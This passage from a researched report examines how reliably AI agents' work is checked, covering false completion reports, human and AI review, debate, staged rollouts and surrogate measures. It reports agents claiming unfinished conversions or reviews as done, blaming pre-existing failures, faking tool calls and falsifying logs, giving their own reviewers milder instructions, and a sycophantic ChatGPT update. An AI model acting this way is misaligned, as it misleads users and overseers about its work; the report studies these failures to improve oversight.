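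After a user challenged a false claim, sorting out the problem took 4.3 further user turns on average and a median of about six minutes of recorded agent activity. These figures cover only the false claims that users caught, and one that nobody challenges may do more harm.

### The argument that models seek apparent success

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that current models have a general tendency to make their work look successful, and that this sometimes gets in the way of doing the work. He saw them oversell results, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on tasks that were large or difficult, outside ordinary software engineering, or hard for a program to check.

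Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks concurrently. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they ran had not changed. In its report, the model described the result as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the conversion, the model acknowledged that it had not.

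Greenblatt bases his argument mainly on his own heavy use of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, along with other people's impressions. He often ran the models unsupervised on tasks near the limit of their abilities, which he acknowledges probably made the problem more common and more visible than in typical use. Others who replied to the post described similar experiences. One wrote that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke something in a program and then claimed, usually without checking, that the failing test was already failing before.

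Greenblatt thinks the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. A grader who reads only the final report might give 0.9 points to one that claims a complete review and 0.7 to one that admits a gap. An agent that has read 150 of 221 files would then get 0.9 by claiming to have read them all. Reading the other 71 wouldn't raise its score, so training reinforces the claim rather than the reading. Rubric-based training can go wrong in much the same way when a lenient verifier gives credit for things an answer only seems to contain.

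Smyth and colleagues suggest a second explanation, that training tasks may usually have been short enough that models did all the work they reported, so training never taught them the difference between finishing a task and saying they had. If the problem is that graders reward false reports, graders need to see the record of the agent's actions. If the problem is that training tasks were too short, developers need to include tasks that are tedious to finish but easy to claim as finished.

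Some evidence supports the first explanation. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. To reduce such claims in GPT-5, it trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. If OpenAI used the same training for these models, rewarding admissions on impossible tasks evidently did not teach them to disclose gaps in feasible ones.

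### Replies, forecasts and newer models

The most detailed reply to Redwood Research's post came from an employee of an AI company who had been calling current models "pretty aligned". The employee accepted Greenblatt's description and concluded that the behaviour was more common than they had thought. But they found it less frightening than the misconduct many researchers had expected from models this capable, such as secretly working against their developers, because the models seemed to be following crude habits and generally admitted their mistakes when asked. Greenblatt mostly agreed, though he was less sure that models never try to cover up mistakes. The employee acknowledged that early versions of Mythos Preview had done so in rare cases.

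Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that, within a year, these problems would be greatly reduced or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models. He gave a 45% chance that they would be almost entirely gone. Both forecasts are for tasks as demanding for future models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on the tasks that are hardest to check.

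Eight months later, the evidence is mixed. One user who replied to the post found that Opus 4.7, released a few days after it, was better at finishing what it started. OverclaimBench shows that misleading reports were still common in later models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5, which underlies Fable 5, to be better aligned than other developers' models, but Fable 5 misled in 75% of its incomplete reviews, about as often as Grok-4.6. The benchmark did not include the models Greenblatt used, so it cannot show whether the problem has shrunk since then. It also left out the newest models, such as Fable 5.2.

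### Is a missing check the cause?

OverclaimBench fits Greenblatt's argument, but it does not show that agents overclaim because work is hard to check. All five scenarios are long reviews whose quality a user would struggle to judge, and the benchmark has no matching set of easily checked tasks. The agents may instead have skipped files because there were so many. Simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaiming, which suggests that size or complexity matters.

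The programming reports complicate the matter further. Software has more automatic checks than any other field, yet more than a third of the sampled reports still contained a false or unsupported claim. But in many of the cases Yang and colleagues describe, the claim went beyond what the checks covered. The tests for the pull request, for example, did not check where the agent had sent the code. Gaps in checking may therefore matter within a single task as well as between tasks.

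An experiment could separate these explanations by giving agents the same files with two different assignments. Half would extract a date from each file, which a program can verify, and half would judge whether each file was ready for approval. Each assignment would have a short version with 20 files and a long one with 200. If checkability matters, the agents judging readiness should make more false claims at both lengths. If tedium is the cause, false claims should increase with length in both assignments. The researchers would also need to limit the number of actions so that no agent could finish. Otherwise the agents extracting dates might read every file and have no incomplete work to report.

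This would test how agents respond to the current task. Greenblatt's claim is about training, and a habit learned from poorly graded tasks could carry over to well-checked ones. To test that, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, showing the grader only the final report for the first copy and both the report and the record of actions for the second. If the first copy overclaimed more on new tasks, the difference in grading would be the cause.

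### Comparing the report with the record

Users can protect themselves from false reports without knowing the cause. The agent's software already logs each file it opens and each command it runs, so a program can compare the agent's report with that log. For a review, the program only has to list the files the agent never opened. This list would have exposed every false claim of a complete review in OverclaimBench, because OverclaimBench identified those claims the same way. Making the list doesn't require judging how good the security audit was.

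Asking the agent for more detail is simpler but less reliable. Greenblatt found that models usually admitted to unfinished work when he asked afterwards. OverclaimBench instructed agents from the start to report the scope of their review, but most agents with incomplete reviews still gave a misleading account.

Claims that a change works or that a new version is live are harder to check against a log. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check them. It breaks a report into separate claims, searches the log for evidence on each, and looks for the researchers' four categories of error. On 2,356 claims from the sampled reports, it caught 87% of the false or unsupported ones and was right about 91% of the claims it flagged. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% and was right about 79% of those it flagged. These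 results may overstate the detector's accuracy, because the annotations used to test it may share some of its errors.

Some claims cannot be settled from a log. Yang and colleagues set aside 56 of their original 395 claims because they could not tell from the records what state the work was in. A log that shows a model received a text also doesn't show whether the model checked it. In the proof review, some agents opened a flawed proof, restated the faulty step in its correct form and approved the proof, reporting that they had checked it line by line. Even agents that touched every file missed about a third of the planted defects.

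The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a related concern in reply to Greenblatt. An AI may fail at alignment research because it is not really trying or because it is not good enough. Logs can help with the first problem, since they show skipped work. In the second case, the AI may report accurately what it did and still reach wrong conclusions. Dai suspects this is the more serious danger because it is harder to notice.

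Agents may also tamper with the log. When OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to the company Hugging Face, some expected a scorer to inspect their records and tried out ways to falsify them. Smyth and colleagues report that METR's investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Training on the comparison would create a subtler problem, because an agent rewarded for opening every file could print one line from each and receive the full reward.

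Companies can still rely on agents' reports in open-ended work, but they need to compare each report with a log and show users any discrepancies alongside the agent's summary. This comparison can verify claims about what the agent did, provided that the log is complete and the agent cannot alter it. Someone still has to review claims that an audit was thorough or a proof is sound, because the comparison cannot verify them.

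## Does review still catch mistakes when there is no answer key?

Most companies with agents in production rely at least partly on people to judge whether the work is sound, and METR's maintainer study suggests that experts catch many problems that automated tests miss. But reviewers often have little time, and they tend to see the agent's answer before forming their own. Companies have therefore added AI reviewers, and researchers are testing ways to make difficult work easier for people to judge.

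### What experienced users approve

By default, Claude Code asks for the user's permission before each action, but users can turn this off. In data that Anthropic collected in late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.

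People may become less careful as they get used to the agent. Anthropic favors a more charitable explanation, that experienced users stop checking every step and watch for signs of trouble instead. A user who approves each action rarely needs to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one. At Anthropic, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The news site The Decoder was more skeptical, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

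The figures fit both readings because Anthropic counted how often users stepped in but not how many mistakes they missed. The interruption rate also depends on how long the turns are. If a new user's turns contain five actions each and an experienced user's contain twenty, interrupting 5% of the short turns means one interruption per 100 actions, while interrupting 9% of the long ones means one per 222. Many interruptions also have little to do with mistakes. Users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up earlier. To settle the matter, someone would have to plant known mistakes in some sessions and compare how many new and experienced users catch.

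### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their output of code changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by the end of the study. The share of changes that the company later undid did not rise.

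The total volume of changes grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company made up much of the difference with automated review:

| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Because the volume grew so much, the percentages understate the increase in code that goes in without a reviewer's comment. Before, about 61 of every 100 changes had no comment. If the volume figure has the same starting point, the company later produced 310 changes for every 100 it had produced before, and about 245 of those 310 had no comment. The total number with a comment also rose, from 39 to about 65. But the typical reviewer still commented on only about three changes a month, while the number they approved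 without comment roughly doubled.

Reviewers did scrutinise AI's work. Compared with other changes by the same author, in the same month and of similar size, changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to acceptance. Reviewers' attention is also declining elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level on changes made with AI, and to 46% on other changes.

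The steady revert rate is weak evidence that review still catches mistakes. Engineers revert a change after someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. This can happen within hours if the change breaks the login page. It is much less likely if the change duplicates existing code, opens a security hole that nobody has used yet, or makes the program a little harder for the next engineer to understand. By the time such damage becomes serious, later changes depend on the faulty one, so the company can't easily remove it.

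Growth in the number of changes also lowers the revert rate. Suppose engineers revert 2% of all changes, always six months after accepting them. A company that accepts 1,000 changes in January and 2,000 in July will revert 20 in July, so its recorded rate for that month will be 1%. He and colleagues acknowledge this dilution and call reverts a short-horizon measure. They also looked for bug fixes following AI-written changes and found no excess, but they only checked the first 14 days. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, and these measures can't support a stronger conclusion.

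### How experts respond to wrong advice

Even a reviewer with enough time may show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can use cases with a known diagnosis and count the wrong recommendations that experts accept.

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that included evaluating AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. The adjusted difference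 was 14 points. Only half of the recommendations contained errors, so the drop in score on those cases was about 28 points if the other cases were unaffected. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians did so.

One possible remedy is to have experts commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered a question, saw the AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

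The averages don't show what happened when a physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no source that supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one source did. These numbers are small, and physicians already persuaded by the AI's answer may have been more inclined to think that the sources supported it. Still, agents' reports usually come with citations and reasons, which could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

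Other studies found less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it seemed to make the errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations and led a pathologist into a harmful error in 12. Much of that good result is due to the AI rarely being wrong, and a company can't count on that when it gives agents work at the limit of their abilities.

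Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct. When later ones were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A long-time user of Claude Code has also seen many correct actions before the first serious mistake, and may be as unprepared for it as the radiologists were.

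### AI models as reviewers

An AI reviewer can read everything an agent produces, but it is less clear how far to trust its verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2023 finding that strong AI judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. Agreement is lower on harder questions of judgement, and in TASTE, the test with safety research proposals, the best model reached only 60%.

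Disagreement with experts is hard to interpret when the experts may be wrong. *Judge AI* (2026) tested a language model on legal cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges did, and its decisions closely resembled those of students. Whether that makes it a better or worse judge depends on how far judges should depart from the letter of the law, which legal scholars have long disputed.

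AI reviewers also seem easy to persuade. In the Redwood Research post about models that seek apparent success, Greenblatt reports that a second copy of the model reviewed straightforward work reasonably well. On harder work, it sometimes accepted a confident write-up's false claims of success, occasionally even when its instructions named the exact kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated looked better despite achieving less, so the reviewers' verdicts could be a poor guide to progress. Greenblatt once asked a model to merge several attempts at improving a score and to describe how they differed. The model did not mention that one attempt had blatantly cheated, but confirmed it at once when asked.

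This is one user's experience with models that are now several generations old, but it suggests some easy precautions. Greenblatt found that reviewers did better when he told them what kind of cheating to look for. He also found that agents that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to milder reviews, so the person who needs the review should write the instructions. That person can also withhold the agent's write-up until the reviewer has examined the work itself.

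Many human reviewers now depend on AI too. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the surveyed developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review of it. If the AI misreads the change, the developer may repeat its mistake, so the two reviews are less independent than they appear. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies accepting an AI judge's verdict only when the judge is confident. It reports that some confident verdicts were wrong, and therefore advises against letting any automated judge make consequential decisions alone.

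### Debate

Suppose a school district asks an agent whether a new reading programme works. The agent goes through 200 studies and concludes that it does. An official who can't read them all could use debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors:

1. One AI model defends the conclusion, and an equally capable one attacks it.
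2. The attacker points out that in the largest study, parents chose whether their child took part, so the children in the programme may have had more help at home.
3. The defender replies that the researchers corrected for this by comparing children with similar earlier scores.
4. The official opens that one study, checks whether the correction is adequate, and decides which model is right.

The official now has to judge one disputed point instead of 200 studies. This works only if the attacker finds the real flaw and the official can recognise it.

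Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people in five experiments. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One pair of statements concerned whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with three short turns each, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, where a single model argued for one answer and participants could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

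Debate clearly helped people who started with wrong beliefs, but their 57.6% accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The two groups also ended only nine points apart, and with about a hundred people in each, that gap could be due to chance. Weighted voting among several human judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges benefited less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop may be due to chance. When similar AI judges discussed a case, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. More varied panels showed the opposite pattern.

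Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, where they could check every verdict. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones by 14 to 16 points. Most of the gain came from the judge endorsing fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objection without checking it.

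A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a company could add this step to its review at little expense. But the critics in this experiment could point to a failing input or a mismatched square in a puzzle, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the method works as well where nobody can run such a check. Carro and colleagues cite early evidence that using debate for training reduces reward hacking, but also a study in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

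### Splitting the question

The official could also have an AI model split the question about the reading programme into smaller ones, an approach called decomposition:

- Did the agent find the relevant studies?
- Do the figures in its report match the studies?
- Did each study compare similar groups of children?
- Are the children in the studies similar enough to the district's own?

When reviewers split a large question into smaller ones, different people or models answer the parts, and someone combines the answers into a verdict. An assistant can check the figures in an afternoon, but experts may disagree about whether results from another country apply to a particular district. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same objection for safety research. Deciding whether a model is safe partly depends on judging how relevant an experiment on another model is, and splitting the larger question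 does not make that judgement easier. They add that existing methods assume a single person can judge each part correctly.

Their reply to their own objection is that decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. How much easier the parts need to be depends on how many there are. If one wrong answer spoils the verdict, and errors on different parts are unrelated, then:

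chance that every part is right = (chance that one part is right)^(number of parts)

Suppose an official would judge a question correctly 60% of the time. If the question is split into four parts, and the official has a 90% chance of judging each part correctly, the chance of getting all four right is 66%, assuming the errors are independent. That is slightly better than judging the question whole. If the chance for each part is 80%, the chance of getting all four right falls to 41%, which is worse than not splitting the question, even though each part is easier than the whole. In practice, errors on different parts are often related, which makes the answers harder to combine.

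Dividing a task into parts can also introduce mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model divided tasks so that people could help with the parts. Given conversations in which an assistant might be deceiving someone, the model asked what each conversation was about but not whether there was deception. For some logic puzzles, it translated each statement into formal logic but left out the step of solving the puzzle. In some cases it also gave confident wrong answers to intermediate questions, and the final step could not catch them. The researchers recommend using at most five or six parts and always including the one that determines the answer.

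Companies can still use review for open-ended work if reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, and a critic that did not do the work then points them to specific weaknesses. This works only if reviewers can recognise a mistake once the critic points it out. A company can test that by planting known mistakes in finished work, adding a critic's objections to some of it, and counting how many mistakes reviewers accept with and without the objections. On tasks that are hard to supervise, reviewers may reject even a correct objection because they share the misconception behind the mistake.

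## Do trial releases catch harm that arrives late?

Companies usually release a new version of a product to a small share of users first, because use may reveal mistakes that reviewers missed. The practice comes from web software, where it works well for problems that appear within days and can be seen in the company's data. Harm from an AI system can take much longer to appear, and some of it may never show up in the company's data.

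### The routine borrowed from web software

A web company that wants to change its search ranking typically goes through four steps:

1. It runs offline tests, which apply the new version to stored examples without showing users the results.
2. It runs an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new version and another group keeps the old one. Because chance decides who gets which, any large difference in how the groups respond is probably due to the version.
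3. If the responses are good, it gives the new version to more and more users over days or weeks.
4. If an important measure falls, such as the number of purchases, it restores the old version.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. The platforms care most about how the business does over a quarter or a year, but they can't wait that long for every decision, so they extrapolate from the short test.

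### Why a short trial misses rare, late harm

Suppose a new version of a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, and the harm takes three months to appear, as it might if someone gradually stopped seeing friends. If the company tries the version on 10,000 users for a week, it will find no cases, because nobody will have used it for long enough.

Extending the trial to three months hardly helps if it stays the same size. The company should then expect one case, but there is a good chance of seeing none:

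chance of no cases = (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

After a trial with no cases, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate of harm is below about three in 10,000. Among 100 million users, up to about 30,000 people could still be harmed.

A single case would also be hard to interpret, because people stop seeing friends for many reasons. If one in 10,000 users of the old version stops seeing friends over the same period, the new version doubles the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, the company would need about 235,000 users in each group for the full three months. The largest AI companies have enough users for this, but they would find it harder to wait three months and to learn which users had been harmed.

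A gradual rollout exposes more users to a new version but doesn't allow much more time for harm to appear. If everyone has the new version after two weeks, nobody is left on the old one for comparison when later harm appears. Frequent updates also make it harder to tell which version caused the harm. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. Someone harmed after three months of use would probably have used at least two versions.

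### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

One of these updates went wrong, and OpenAI later described the failure in unusual detail. The version of GPT-4o that it released on 24 and 25 April 2025 was sycophantic, meaning it tended to please users at the expense of honest or useful answers. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this reward and other changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

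Before OpenAI released the new version, its offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company had to weigh the good test results against a few people's unease, and it decided to launch the new version.

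The A/B test was unlikely to contradict the training, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down among other responses, and the developers had just trained the model to earn more approval. Goodhart's law applied twice, since the developers used the same proxy to train the model and then to help decide whether to approve it. A trial is a more independent check if it measures something the developer did not train on.

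In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the AI researcher Lambert (2025) estimates that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check before the release. Lambert also asks whether the new version was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, an average over all users would have hidden the problem even without the thumbs-up reward, because most conversations would have improved.

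The final step of the routine worked well. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that the model was misbehaving. That night they changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to the model, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. They could act this quickly because users notice flattery in their first conversation. OpenAI also names emotional over-reliance as a concern with such behaviour. That would presumably take longer to develop, and restoring the previous version would not have reversed it.

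### What OpenAI promised and what it has reported since

After the reversal, OpenAI promised to treat issues such as deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, and to act on qualitative signals of them "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some models earlier.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise about blocking launches. In its August 2025 and May 2026 posts on how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations, OpenAI reports better behaviour but doesn't mention holding back a launch because testers were uneasy. The public might never hear of such a decision, so this omission is weak evidence either way.

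The models seem to have improved. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that, in real use, a later update to GPT-5 led to 65% fewer responses that fell short of the company's mental health standards.

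The August 2025 post also acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer its safeguards should have prevented. A test of short conversations would record only the first response.

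OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy. The company trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs from different points in a conversation. A separate model also writes short notes about serious risks, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time in later chats. In long simulated conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean going from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

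These tests assess ChatGPT's replies, and nobody measured what happened to the people in real conversations afterwards. A safe reply is an early measure that OpenAI has good reason to think is linked to the outcome it cares about. Statisticians have worked out when such a substitution is valid.

### Predicting a late outcome from an early one

A surrogate is an early measure used to predict an outcome that arrives later. Doctors use the size of a tumour to predict survival, for example. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early measures into one prediction:

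1. Use past data to learn what late outcome to expect for each combination of early measures and background characteristics, such as age.
2. Run a new trial for a short time, and use its early measures to predict each participant's late outcome.
3. Compare the average predictions for the two groups:

predicted late effect = average prediction with the new version − average prediction with the old version

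Suppose a company's past data shows that for each extra day people used its app in their first week, they were 4 percentage points more likely to still subscribe after six months. In a new trial, an update raises average first-week use from 3.0 days to 3.2. After one week, the company can predict that the update will raise the six-month subscription rate by 0.2 × 4, or 0.8 percentage points.

The method requires that the trial assign people to the two versions at random, or as good as randomly. It also depends on two stronger assumptions. Let W be the version someone gets, S the early measures, Y the late outcome and X the person's background. The first assumption, surrogacy, is:

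Y is independent of W, given S and X

The first assumption is that two people with the same background and the same early measures have the same prospects whichever version they used. This holds if the version affects the late outcome only through the early measures, and if no hidden factor influences both the early measures and the late outcome. The second assumption, comparability, is that early measures predict the late outcome in the new trial just as they did in the past data. According to *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), both assumptions require the relationship between early and late outcomes to stay the same, between the treated and untreated groups for the first assumption and between the old data and the new experiment for the second.

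The data usually can't show whether these assumptions are true. The new trial has no late outcomes yet, and in the setup that Athey and colleagues study, the past data doesn't include the treatment. The prediction can therefore look precise and still be wrong. A company can find out whether it is wrong only by running some trials until the late outcome arrives.

Some of these checks have gone well. Athey and colleagues used data from a job-training programme at four sites in California, where researchers had followed participants for nine years. They set aside the late results from one site, Riverside, and used the other three to learn how early results relate to late ones. Eighteen months of early data were enough to produce a close estimate of the programme's nine-year effect on employment at Riverside.

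*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared launch decisions based on predictions with the decisions Netflix would have made after two months. Netflix would have launched 79% of the changes that the predictions favored, and the predictions favored 65% of all the changes it would have launched. Sigerson and colleagues cite a more reassuring figure, 95% agreement between decisions at two weeks and at two months across 200 Netflix tests.

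These numbers are compatible if most changes don't deserve a launch. Suppose 20 of the 200 did. The early predictions would identify 13 of them, miss seven and lead to three or four wrong approvals, and the two sets of decisions would still agree about 95% of the time. When few changes are good or harmful, a short test can miss many of them even if the rate of agreement is high. Two months is also too short to reveal a harm that takes a year to appear.

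### When early and late results point in opposite directions

Participants in the workshop thought that a change rarely helps at first and harms later, or the reverse. Sigerson and colleagues give examples where it did happen, several of them involving the quality of what people see:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook applied fewer quality filters, such as those against clickbait, for a random group of users | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
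| YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Less time spent on the site | More time spent on it after a year |

A sycophantic chatbot may belong in this group, since it gives people lower-quality answers that they like at first. If so, the finding that reversals are rare is less reassuring for chatbots than for most web software. Sigerson and colleagues note that systematic public evidence for this finding is scarce, partly because companies stop most tests with very good or very bad early results and continue only a selection.

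This research is also difficult to apply to safety because the late outcomes in these studies are mostly things a business wants, such as visits and time spent. Someone who becomes unhealthily dependent on a chatbot may use it more, both in the first week and a year later, in which case a longer test would make the harm look like an even greater success.

Optimising an early measure can also break the link that made it useful. In the app example, people probably opened the app on more days because they found it helpful, and kept their subscriptions for the same reason. Suppose the company sends everyone a daily reminder, and the average rises from 3.0 days to 3.5. Based on the old relationship, subscriptions should rise by two points. But the reminders haven't made the app more helpful, and they may annoy people into leaving. The early measure doesn't capture that annoyance, so surrogacy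 fails. A workshop participant described a similar case, in which engagement after seven days predicts engagement after 60, until a team raises the first number by sending a notification every seven days.

Using several early measures offers some protection. Athey and colleagues describe a company that uses clicks on advertisements to predict purchases. The prediction works for informative advertisements but fails for clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website reduces the error, because people who clicked by mistake tend to leave. A developer can also add measures, but training a model on all of them would recreate the problem.

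### A heart drug that improved the early measure

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, is the best-known case of a surrogate measure that failed. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if they have many extra heartbeats. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, without verified evidence that this prevented deaths.

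The researchers first gave patients one of three drugs and recorded their heartbeats. The treatment suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, or 75%, and only those patients went on to the comparison, in which chance decided who received the drug and who received a placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after ten months on average:

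| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| All deaths | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The researchers stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs, compared with 26 among 743 on placebo.

The trial included only patients whose extra heartbeats had responded to treatment, so a forecast based on that early measure would have strongly favored the drugs. The drugs evidently also affected survival in some other way. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Pratt and Moye, 1990) suggests that they caused dangerous heart rhythms, possibly through a mechanism specific to these patients.

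Earlier drug-company data on more than 3,000 patients had given no indication of this danger. CAST found it with far fewer patients because it had a random comparison group and counted deaths for long enough. The excess deaths occurred throughout the trial. If deaths were spread evenly, a one-week trial of the same size would have recorded about 1.3 deaths on the drugs and 0.5 on placebo, too few to show that the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

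People can also apply evidence of harm too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied CAST's result to patients with other kinds of heart disease, for whom they had no direct evidence. Extending a result to a new group assumes that the group is comparable to the one studied, whether the result is a warning or a promising one.

### Clinics that measured both errors and recovery

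Very few AI deployments have measured both an early and a late outcome in the same setting. One at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, is an exception. Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and an internship. A tool called AI Consult, based on GPT-4o, reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must acknowledge a red alert before they continue, but they make the final decision.

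*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits in early 2025, after Penda had given the tool to a random half of its officers. Independent physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reductions were larger, at 19% and 22%, when an AI model, GPT-4.1, graded the visits instead.

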